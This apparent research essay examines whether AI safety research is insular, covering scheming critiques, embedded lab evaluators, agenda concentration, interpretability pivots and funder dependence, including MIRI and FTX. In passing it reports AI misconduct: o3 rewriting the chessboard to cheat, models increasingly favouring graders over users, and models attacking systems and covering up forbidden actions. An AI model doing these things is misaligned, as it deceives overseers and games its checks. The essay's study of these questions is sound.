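Roytburg and Miller measured who works together, not who reads or cites whom, and they left out preprints and forum posts. Their study is therefore little help in judging how isolated AI safety is from mainstream machine learning. Citations between the two fields would be a better measure. The sample does provide some evidence against isolation, since it includes 2,874 papers purely on safety and nine of the 12 venues were general conferences on AI or language processing. However, the keywords probably captured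 many authors with no connection to the circle.

### Do close communities see scheming everywhere?

Insularity does the most damage if it leads researchers to false beliefs. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warned that this could happen in research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that an AI's developers did not intend. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so their criticism comes from within AI safety.

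They compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The researchers were devoted to their animals and remembered the most impressive moments. Then Herb Terrace, who had also hoped for success, recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it, and the funding disappeared after he published this.

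Summerfield and colleagues noted that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming. These authors belonged to a tight-knit community that expected AGI soon, which created a constant risk of bias and groupthink. The critics complained that the evidence was often anecdotal, many studies lacked control conditions, nobody had a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and authors described models as if they had human intentions. One study tested whether models would cheat at chess against a very strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, which the critics accepted as cheating, but the study's definition of cheating also covered unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. As far as the critics could tell, none of the main studies they discussed had gone through formal peer review.

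A researcher who had worked on four of the studies welcomed the critique and agreed that controls are essential for finding out how likely a model is to misbehave, but argued that one clear violation is enough when a test is meant to disprove the claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher also argued that beliefs and goals are the best terms for describing the character a model plays. The researcher rejected the suggestion that one team had only "admitted" in an appendix how contrived its scenario was, since the team had said so prominently, and did not address the charge of groupthink in the reply.

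That charge is plausible, but Summerfield and colleagues did not test it. Someone could do so by giving the same transcripts to researchers inside and outside the community and comparing how often each group sees scheming. Meanwhile, the evidence has become more systematic and now includes a trend over the course of training, which is much stronger evidence than an anecdote. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI which found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favor what their grader prefers over what users ask for.

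Overinterpreting signs of scheming would fit threat rigidity, since people under stress focus on prominent cues and see what they expect. But the ape researchers made the same kind of mistake when they were hopeful, not frightened. If the comparison is good, affection for a hypothesis and a lack of skeptical colleagues are enough to cause overinterpretation without any threat.

### Is the circle opening as the field grows?

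The field's immaturity could explain how the circle formed. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Few outsiders were able or willing to judge the work, and a small team had little time to vet strangers. But academics' contempt also threatens a group's standing, and threat rigidity predicts that the group will become more insular in response, so the circle's origins are consistent with both explanations.

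How the circle changes as the field grows is more informative. If immaturity explains why the circle is closed, it should open up even if its members remain afraid, whereas threat rigidity predicts that it will stay closed while the fear lasts. The fear has lasted. Transformer reports that many in the field expect superintelligent AI to drastically disrupt or destroy humanity within a decade.

Interest from outside has grown. Applications to MATS, a program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Saphra says computer science departments have plenty of students who want to work on safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found that safety publications have increased since 2016, many of them about making reinforcement learning safe.

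Some readers who replied to Transformer thought its criticism was years out of date. One said that before ChatGPT, training programs recruited mainly among effective altruists and the rationalists around LessWrong because most interested people were there. Now BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, advertises on LinkedIn. Another reader said that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, and that the UK AI Security Institute received so many good proposals for a £15 million grant program that it could fund only half of the projects it wanted to.

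These changes favor the immaturity explanation, but not conclusively. The readers gave no data, and the number of people applying doesn't show whom the field lets in. MATS is now almost as selective as Harvard. Growth could make personal connections more valuable for a while. Mentors who have time to study 50 applications closely can study half of 100 but only 2.5 percent of 2,000, so they may be tempted to rely on a friend's recommendation. It would help to know what share of successful applicants already knew someone at the program, and whether that share is falling.

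### How independent are the embedded assessors?

AI companies have recently let outsiders examine their work much more closely. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot assessment, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face.

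OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered all four credible but pointed out that they were getting less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

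Anthropic wants evaluators who own no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator can meet that standard and still belong to the same circle as the people being assessed, with the same friends and assumptions.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges appreciated this candor but argued that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw. He added that METR had too few people for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. Apollo has a different kind of tie, having done joint research with a company it is assessing. It negotiated the right to tell the public about the conditions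 and limits of its work.

These ties matter more when the public cannot see the evidence. In November METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could report its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

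Threat rigidity would not lead a company to invite critics to inspect confidential work. Choosing mostly familiar critics fits the theory better, much like the old routines at Gilbert's newspapers. Immaturity explains that choice at least as well, because few people outside the circle know how to evaluate a frontier model, and Anthropic requires expertise. Outside pressure may also have contributed, because both companies tied their plans to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators.

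Assessors who know a lab well are better suited to finding broken rules than mistaken beliefs they share with it. METR's staff know enough to notice if Anthropic breaks its own safety rules, and might report it even if they have friends there. But if METR and Anthropic both wrongly believe that a certain test can detect scheming, neither is likely to question it. Assessors from Accenture might be more willing to ask why anyone trusts the test, but would probably find it harder to judge the answer.

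## Convergence on a few research directions

People who share friends, reviewers and assumptions may choose the same research projects. That counts as agenda narrowing only if the variety of projects has fallen over time, so a short list of popular projects today doesn't prove it.

AI safety research could look narrow for three reasons. An organization may drop its alternatives, as MIRI did in 2017 when it scaled back the agenda closest to mainstream machine learning. Researchers at many organizations may converge on the same few directions. Or the field may never have had many directions, because so few people worked in it. Threat rigidity could explain the first two, but if the field was always narrow, its immaturity is a better explanation.

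A field's research can become more concentrated even as each organization in it takes on more directions. Suppose ten groups each study a different problem, and each then adds a team, as large as its existing one, to study how neural networks work internally. Every group now pursues two directions instead of one, but half of the field's researchers work on the same problem.

### Counting research directions

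A simple count of directions exaggerates variety if most people work on two or three of them. The effective number of directions corrects for this. If $s_i$ is the share of people or papers in direction $i$, the effective number is

$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If four directions are equally popular, $N$ is 4. If one direction has 70 percent of the people and three others have 10 percent each, the squared shares add up to 0.52, and $N$ is only 1.9. In the example of the ten groups, $N$ falls from 10 to 3.6.

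Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts a year of papers and blog posts, up to November 2025, into research agendas. For most agendas it also estimates the number of full-time staff. Its lists give these results:

| What is counted | Directions | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and posts, by agenda | 74 | 42 |
| Papers and posts, by broad family of agendas | 7 | 4.5 |
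| Staff, by agenda | 63 | 34 |
| Staff, including post-training teams at AI companies | 64 | 17 |

How narrow the field looks depends heavily on how finely one divides the work. It does not look narrow when divided by agenda, because the most popular agenda, attacking current models to see how they fail, has 57 of the 772 entries, or about 7 percent. But nearly four-fifths of the entries belong to three broad families: shaping the behavior of current models, studying their internals, and testing them.

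The staff figures are rougher. Arb Research gives ranges as wide as 10 to 100 people, and the table uses the midpoints, with 100 for any agenda listed as "100+". Using the bottom of every range lowers the effective number from 34 to 22, and using the top raises it to 36. The effective number also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Post-training teams adjust a model's behavior after its initial training, partly for safety and partly to improve the product. Arb Research thinks more than 500 people do this, and adding 500 of them as a single direction halves the effective number.

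Excluding those teams, and using midpoint estimates, about a third of the staff study the internals of models and about 2 percent work on theory. The theory figure does not include agent foundations, the research direction closest to MIRI's old mathematics, and there is no estimate of how many staff work on it.

Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so it missed private work and probably many early ideas. It also listed some papers more than once; *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, for example, appears under three agendas. Papers that criticize a method count as work on that method, so a direction can look most active while people are losing confidence in it.

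These figures cover only one year, and the 2023 edition of the review doesn't help identify a trend. It had about 200 links, compared with about 800 in 2025, and Arb Research attributes the increase to both growth and a more thorough search. The categories also changed between editions, and splitting every category into two equal halves would double the effective number even if the research stayed the same. Finding out whether the field has narrowed would require sorting several years of papers into the same set of categories.

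There is some evidence that new directions can still attract people. Researchers discovered that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave much more broadly, an effect they call emergent misalignment. The 2025 review describes this as a new agenda and already lists 17 papers and posts on it. A field that could only repeat its well-learned responses would probably not have taken up a surprising finding so quickly, although a rush to a new topic can also be a form of crowding.

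Different agendas may also depend on the same assumption. Arb Research describes a small group of theorists who worry that future AI may not run on the same kind of computation as today's models. In that case, methods that read or adjust a model's internal numbers might not work on it, and dozens of agendas could fail together. The number of independent approaches may therefore be much smaller than any of the figures in the table.

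### The rise of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior in terms of its internal computations, is the clearest example of a favored research direction in AI safety. Its advocates hope it will let people predict what a model will do in new situations, or notice that it is deceiving them.

Early interpretability work looked at individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. Nick Cammarata, who took part, gives a short history in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. Some neurons were hard to understand because they responded to unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts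 into the same ones.

If superposition is right, researchers have to unpack the concepts before they can study them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. In its basic form, training minimizes

$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

Here $x$ is the original activity, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes using many features. Ideally, one feature would stand for cats and another for cars.

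By 2025 this was a large field. Arb Research lists 44 papers and posts on sparse autoencoders and similar methods, more than on any other topic except attacks on current models, and estimates that 50 to 100 people worked on them. For the broader effort to reverse-engineer networks, it lists 33 papers and posts and estimates that 100 to 200 people were involved.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has complained that mechanistic interpretability became prominent because Anthropic's leadership and grantmakers favored it. Arb Research's review fits this complaint but doesn't prove it. The review lists the funders of sparse autoencoder research as "everyone, roughly", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *The Urgency of Interpretability* in 2025. But leaders and grantmakers may have backed the work because it looked promising, and it would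 also have appealed to students, who can run useful experiments on small models. Hendrycks also isn't neutral, since he has promoted a rival approach that starts from high-level concepts instead of individual components, and he advises xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

Even if he is right, favor from powerful people differs from threat rigidity because it would explain the crowding by influence rather than fear.

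### Two teams change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, reported negative results in 2025, and said it would give them lower priority. Other papers from that year also reported problems with the method. One found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which casts doubt on the idea that these features are the network's real building blocks.

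*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025) described a broader change in the team's work over the previous year, from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve specific problems on the way to AGI. The team now chooses problems according to its comparative advantage and measures progress by experiment. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said he had been influenced by, among other studies, Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detects that it is being tested.

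Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand fully how neural networks work by taking them apart. It now puts more effort into research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and into new ways of describing how models think.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly new needs, not disappointing results. Safety staff usually monitor a model by reading its outputs and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden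 actions. Investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it did these things, and they may be able to find out by examining its internal activity.

DeepMind's change is good evidence against rigidity, because the team scaled back its work on a fashionable method after its own experiments gave poor results. Anthropic's is harder to interpret. The team set new priorities after the danger had become more vivid, whereas a rigid team would have worked harder on its established program. But it had not abandoned its old tools, since Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) still included new work on sparse autoencoders.

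Gilbert's distinction between resources and routines also applies here. Both teams changed their goals but kept their specialty, looking inside models. Choosing problems by comparative advantage means choosing what one already does well, which is close to a definition of a well-learned response but is also sensible. It would stop being sensible if a team kept choosing interpretability problems after someone had shown that a simpler method from outside the specialty worked better.

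### When agreement is evidence

Convergence can be good news if researchers reached the same conclusion separately. People often trace this argument to John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano were all working on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. He called this "convergent evolution" because they had come to it from extremely different directions.

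Wentworth's explanation was that the main obstacles to alignment are not obvious at the start. Most people begin by asking how to align an AI and take years to work out where the difficulty lies. He had already met similar obstacles in biology and economics. He thought people's views tend to converge the longer they stay in the field, and that many disagreed with him because they were still new. If so, agreement among experienced researchers is a sign of progress, and asking some of them to do something different just for variety would be a waste.

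The researchers' agreement is stronger evidence that they are right if they reached it independently. Suppose there are ten candidate problems and only one is the bottleneck. Each researcher picks the right one 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If three researchers choose independently and all agree, the probability that they are right is 96 percent, because three people would rarely make the same mistake by chance. If all three took their choice from a single teacher who is no better than they are, the probability is still 40 percent.

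A small chance of a common source does a lot of damage. If there is a 10 percent chance that all three followed the same teacher, and they otherwise chose independently, then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{0.1\times0.4+0.9\times0.4^3}{0.1+0.9\times\left(0.4^3+9\times(0.6/9)^3\right)}\approx0.61$$

The probability drops from 96 to 61 percent because copying produces agreement every time, while independent researchers agree only about 7 percent of the time. Agreement among three people is therefore also a reason to suspect copying.

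Wentworth acknowledged that he had not developed his views "completely independently". He read Yudkowsky's essays in college, followed MIRI's work for years, and attended its summer program in 2019. Garrabrant worked at MIRI. Wentworth replied that many people had followed MIRI just as closely without coming to agree with it, including plenty of its own employees. Exposure to MIRI is therefore not enough to produce his views, but may still have made them more likely.

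His example is also open to selection bias. If 50 researchers chose at random among ten problems, each problem would get five researchers on average, so it would be easy to find three who agreed. A better test would be to record everyone's starting point and early influences, then count how many moved toward the same problem and how many moved away.

At the end of its review, Arb Research quotes Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations. He recalls that his research partnerships mostly drifted apart over a decade, until conversations with Garrabrant and his usual colleagues began to bring them into "a shared space". They may have found the truth from several sides, but they had also been talking to one another for years, which could also explain the convergence.

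Despite the convergence that Wentworth described, Arb Research estimates that only 1 to 10 people were working on his approach, natural abstractions, in 2025. Far more people have worked on interpretability, and its history suggests that agreement can mislead researchers in another way.

Cammarata now argues that much of the field, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition. Early researchers could understand almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model they studied most. He blames weak tools and flaws in the model's design. In a version with ordinary design improvements, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models also have simple descriptions and predictable behavior.

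Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, benefits if it is true. If he is right, many capable people agreed for years because they had all learned from the same few examples. They could have made the same mistake without knowing one another or being afraid of anything.

### The case for spreading bets

When nobody knows which approach will work, a field can do better by backing several, even if everyone agrees on which one is most promising. This is because the hundredth person on a project usually adds less than the first.

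Suppose 100 researchers can work on approach A, which has a 30 percent chance of being sound, or approach B, which has a 10 percent chance. If an approach is sound, a team of $n$ people completes it in time with probability $n/(n+20)$. Putting everyone on A gives a 25 percent chance of success. Moving 31 people to B raises the chance that at least one approach succeeds to about 28 percent, assuming the two outcomes are independent. Even if B had only a 2 percent chance of being sound, assigning about five people to it would still be worthwhile.

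These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on two assumptions. If a team achieves nothing until it has 50 members, spreading people thinly is worse than concentrating them. And if A and B rely on the same idea about what advanced AI will be like, backing both offers much less protection.

The argument also concerns the field more than any one group. A team of six may be right to put everyone on direction A, since it would accomplish little if it split between two projects. But if 20 teams reason this way, nobody works on direction B. Noticing that gap requires looking at the whole field, and funders are best placed to fill it.

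The arguments for convergence and for spreading bets conflict less than they seem to. If researchers independently agree on direction A, that is a reason to think A is more likely to be sound, and so to assign more people to it. Assigning everyone to A would be justified only if the alternatives had almost no chance of being sound, or if A still had plenty of useful work for the last few people to do.

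### Short timelines and long projects

Short timelines can narrow a field even if nobody in it is rigid. Suppose one project takes one year, another takes five years and would be twice as valuable, and neither is useful unless it is finished before AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI arriving is 10 percent a year, the longer project has a 59 percent chance of finishing in time and is the better choice. At 30 percent a year, its chance is only 17 percent, and the shorter project has about twice the expected value.

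| Chance of AGI each year | Expected value of one-year project | Expected value of five-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.34 |

Even a calm planner would drop long projects as timelines shortened. Anthropic's interest in results within 6 to 18 months is consistent with such planning, although Lindsey attributes it to current safety needs. MIRI gave up its software program partly because the work seemed too slow to finish before AGI.

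Threat rigidity predicts that organizations will reject unfamiliar projects even when they are quick, whereas a deadline is a reason to reject slow projects, familiar or not. If organizations with short timelines also turned down unfamiliar ideas that someone could test in three months, rigidity would be the better explanation. A list of rejected proposals, with the time each would have taken, would be better evidence than any count of published papers. On the public evidence, the two interpretability teams did nearly the opposite of what rigidity predicts, since both moved away from the long program they knew best.

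Both teams did move in the same direction, however, and Nanda had been watching Anthropic's work. George and colleagues expect organizations that feel a loss of control to copy successful peers. But the two teams also faced many of the same problems, so they could have reached the same conclusion independently. Either way, the risk for the field is that if every large team prefers results within 18 months, work that takes five years has to be done elsewhere, even if each team's decision was sensible.

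Goodfire is still pursuing the ambitious goal of understanding whole networks, and Cammarata wants to test explanations with experiments on a scale that only AI agents could manage. If agents can do five years of this work in one, short timelines will no longer be a good reason to avoid it.

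## Dependence on a few funders

A research direction that most teams neglect survives only if someone funds it. Most philanthropic money in AI safety comes from one grantmaker, whose preferences could narrow the field even if nobody in it felt threatened.

### How concentrated the money is

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, estimates what each funder gives to AI safety:

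| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | $63 million |

The last row assumes that two of the smaller funders give the same amount in both years. On these estimates, Coefficient gave 72 percent of the money in 2025 and will give 56 percent in 2026. The effective number of funders, calculated the same way as the effective number of research directions, rises from 1.8 to 2.7.

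The estimates are rough, and they count some money twice because Coefficient Giving also supports other grantmakers on the list. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives Coefficient's own 2025 total as $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. The funders also overlap, since Lightcone Commons, one of the new ones, started with money from both Tallinn and Moskovitz.

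These figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety staff, which could be a large sum given the size of their post-training teams. They also leave out government funding. The UK AI Security Institute's £15 million grant program equals about 1 percent of the philanthropic total expected for 2026. In the United States, federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, according to Transformer.

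### How money can shape research without fear

Researchers learn what a funder likes and propose more of it. Hendrycks describes this kind of influence when he complains that grantmakers helped make mechanistic interpretability popular. Someone with an unusual idea and a 30 percent chance of persuading any one funder has a 66 percent chance of persuading at least one of three, if the three judge independently. The chance stays at 30 percent if there is only one funder or if all three rely on the same adviser.

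A funder can also decide which groups grow. Coefficient encourages grantees it believes in to propose bigger budgets. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That is nearly as much as Coefficient committed to the whole area in 2024.

Personal contacts matter more when funders go looking for projects. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient usually finds grants through its own research instead of applications and says its main constraint is staff time. Twelve days after first speaking to Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for the institute he founded to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The grant went outside the usual circle, but few strangers have a credential like Tsimerman's Fields Medal.

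A charity with one large, secure donor has less need to publish than one that relies on small gifts, because it can make its case to the donor in private and doesn't have to show the public what it does.

Finally, dependence discourages groups from criticizing their funders. In a hypothetical case, a group with a budget of $7 million gets 60 percent of it from one funder and thinks that criticizing the funder carries a 5 percent risk of losing the grant. The expected loss from speaking up is $210,000. If the funder provided only 10 percent of the budget, the expected loss would be $35,000. The real effect is hard to observe because critics who stay silent leave no record. However, Transformer published its long complaint about the field's insularity while Coefficient was its main funder.

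### MIRI's grants and its move to secrecy

Open Philanthropy made its first substantial grant to MIRI, of $500,000, in 2016. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year but had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei helped assess the research as technical advisers, and eight outside reviewers, mostly computer science professors, judged the quality of individual papers. Open Philanthropy concluded that the work it had reviewed was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they discussed the work for much longer than they had time to.

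Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, gave the money partly because it was unsure of this verdict and partly to support variety, since MIRI thought so differently from everyone else.

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, raising its annual support from $500,000 to $1.25 million. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) gives two reasons for the increase. A machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy trusted had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very favorably, and a large grant would look less like a special endorsement now that Open Philanthropy also funded other AI safety groups. One reviewer had this much influence on MIRI's funding because one funder had so much of the money.

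Comparing these grants with MIRI's total income shows when it became dependent:

| Year | MIRI's income | From Open Philanthropy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About $2.3 million | $500,000 | 22% |
| 2017 | $5.85 million | $1.25 million | 21% |
| 2018 | $5.1 million | $1.4 million | 27% |
| 2020 | $6.4 million | $4.38 million | 69% |

The rest of the 2020 income was $903,000 from SFF and about $1.1 million from everyone else, as MIRI reported that December.

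MIRI announced its secrecy policy in November 2018, when Open Philanthropy provided about a quarter of its income. In 2017 cryptocurrency donors had given about 42 percent of the total, twice as much as Open Philanthropy. MIRI came to depend heavily on one funder only after it had become secretive, so that dependence cannot have caused the policy.

Secrecy may have contributed to the dependence on a few funders, because some smaller donors complained that they could no longer judge the work. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), the number of donors fell by 16 percent in 2018, and new donors by 27 percent. But most of the year had passed before the announcement, and cryptocurrency donations also fell after the 2017 boom.

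Open Philanthropy, meanwhile, increased its support, so publishing less evidently did not put off the donor that mattered most. In February 2019, three months after the announcement, it added a two-year grant that eventually came to $2.65 million, and in 2020 it added another of $7.7 million. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount.

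Large donors can also see work that small donors and the public can't. During the 2016 review, MIRI presented an unpublished result on logical induction to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a program officer, who both wrote reviews. MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential.

### Money made secrecy affordable

Secure funding fits the dates better than dependence on one funder does. In 2016 Soares told Open Philanthropy that he would spend no additional time on fundraising if MIRI could operate on $3 million to $4 million a year and had two years of reserves. According to MIRI (2018), in November 2018 it was spending about $3.5 million a year and had reserves for about a year and a half. MIRI had nearly reached the financial security that Soares had described in 2016, before he had a secrecy policy to defend. This supports his later statement that easier funding had made the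 policy workable.

The funding does not explain why MIRI wanted secrecy. MIRI began withholding more results in early 2017, before its first big windfall, a surprise gift of $1.01 million, arrived on May 30 (*Updates to the research team, and a major donation*, 2017). The large Open Philanthropy grant followed in October and a record fundraiser in December. The formal secrecy rule came after the money. This order fits an organization that already had reasons to keep quiet and then had enough money to sustain it.

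MIRI also shows little sign of having chosen its topics to please its funder. Open Philanthropy believed that safety research worked best when closely tied to machine learning. It hoped MIRI's newer machine learning agenda would produce good results, and wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support without them or a stronger case for MIRI's older mathematical work. In 2017 MIRI cut back the machine learning agenda, but Open Philanthropy more than doubled its annual support because of the mathematical work it had previously doubted.

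By 2020 MIRI's funding was more fragile. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes Open Philanthropy's policy of usually not providing more than half of a group's money, because the group's funding would then be "fragile". The 2020 grant was an exception, expected to bring Open Philanthropy's share to about 60 percent of MIRI's budget for two years (MIRI 2020). Part of the money was to come from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with Delo, but other donors covered his share and MIRI received the full amount. A large intermediary can protect a group from the loss of a donor, but the group then depends on the intermediary.

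MIRI's dependence on Open Philanthropy eased in May 2021, when an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave it $15.6 million and Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave $4.4 million. The larger gift came with a spending limit of $2.5 million a year until 2025, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), so it provided security for years. The gifts should have led MIRI to publish more if that dependence had been keeping it quiet, but less if secure funding was what allowed it to stay quiet. Records of what MIRI withheld before and after the gifts would help to distinguish between these explanations.

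MIRI's funding has since become concentrated again. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Moskovitz out of about $16.3 million raised between December 2025 and early 2026.

### The collapse of FTX

A sudden loss of money across the whole field would be a better test than one institute's history, and something close to this happened in November 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, which ended the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues. The fund had opened that February, planning to give away at least $100 million within the year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had made about $132 million in grants and investments in AI safety and several other causes. Its staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would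 probably be unable to honor many of its promises.

Some groups also had to give money back. Effective Ventures, the legal home of several effective altruism projects, agreed to return about $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate. But Anthropic kept the roughly $500 million that FTX had paid for its shares, and the estate sold those shares to other investors.

Open Philanthropy, whose own assets had shrunk that year, paused most new commitments in AI safety and related areas, then resumed in January 2023 with a higher bar. But it also invited applications from groups that FTX had left short of money, and SFF advertised its fast-track grants. Two new funders, AISTOF and Manifund, appeared in 2023, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. AISTOF has several donors and tries to fill urgent gaps, while Manifund publishes its grants and lets independent regrantors decide where to give.

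This looks more like a search for new money than a retreat into habit, and George and colleagues would expect such a search after a loss of resources. A higher bar isn't necessarily a sign of rigidity either, because any funder with less money and more applicants has to turn more of them down. A bar that rose further for unfamiliar projects than for familiar ones would suggest rigidity.

It is harder to tell whether research agendas narrowed. Arb Research's annual reviews began only in 2023, so they can't be used to compare research before and after FTX's bankruptcy. OpenAI also released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy, which made AGI seem closer to many people and drew new researchers and donors to AI safety. Any change in research during 2023 could be due to the lost funding, greater alarm about AGI, or the arrival of these researchers and donors.

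A comparison group would help to separate these effects. Researchers could compare groups that were expecting FTX money with similar groups that were not, since both saw ChatGPT arrive. If the first kind went from three research directions to two on average, and the second from three to 2.5, the estimated effect of losing FTX money would be

$$(2-3)-(2.5-3)=-0.5$$

or half a direction per group. Even this would probably understate the effect, because Open Philanthropy's higher bar threatened groups that had never dealt with FTX. And FTX did not choose its grantees at random, so the two kinds of group may have been heading in different directions already.

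### Attempts to widen the pool

Coefficient says it is giving more because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and the world is not ready. It is a good place to look for threat rigidity because it feels the danger and has plenty of money. The theory predicts that control will become more centralized, but Coefficient moved decisions down to the grantmakers who know each case best. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Coefficient also shortened its investigations, so its staff may take in less information before they decide, as the theory predicts. Both changes save time, and an organization that expected AGI soon but did not feel threatened might make them too.

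Coefficient is also trying to create new groups. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind* (2026), an open call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. An open call can reach people Coefficient doesn't already know, although it says it particularly hopes to attract staff from the leading AI companies. It expects to keep turning down many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

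Coefficient has recruited more donors as well. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that it directed over $200 million in 2025 from sources other than Good Ventures, more than double the previous year's amount. The 2025 amount was about a fifth of Coefficient's giving across all causes. More donors make a group's income safer but add little variety to the research if the same staff choose the grants.

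Manifund spreads funding decisions more widely. In 2025 it made 234 grants, slightly more than Coefficient's 226, with about 1.5 percent as much money. Its average grant was about $26,000, compared with $1.8 million at Coefficient, so it can support many unusual ideas but cannot pay for a large institute.

The next big donors may come from the AI companies. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If hundreds of employees each decided where to give, the field would depend less on Moskovitz and Tallinn. But the employees' wealth would rise and fall together, and some of the groups they support may need to criticize the company that made their donors rich.

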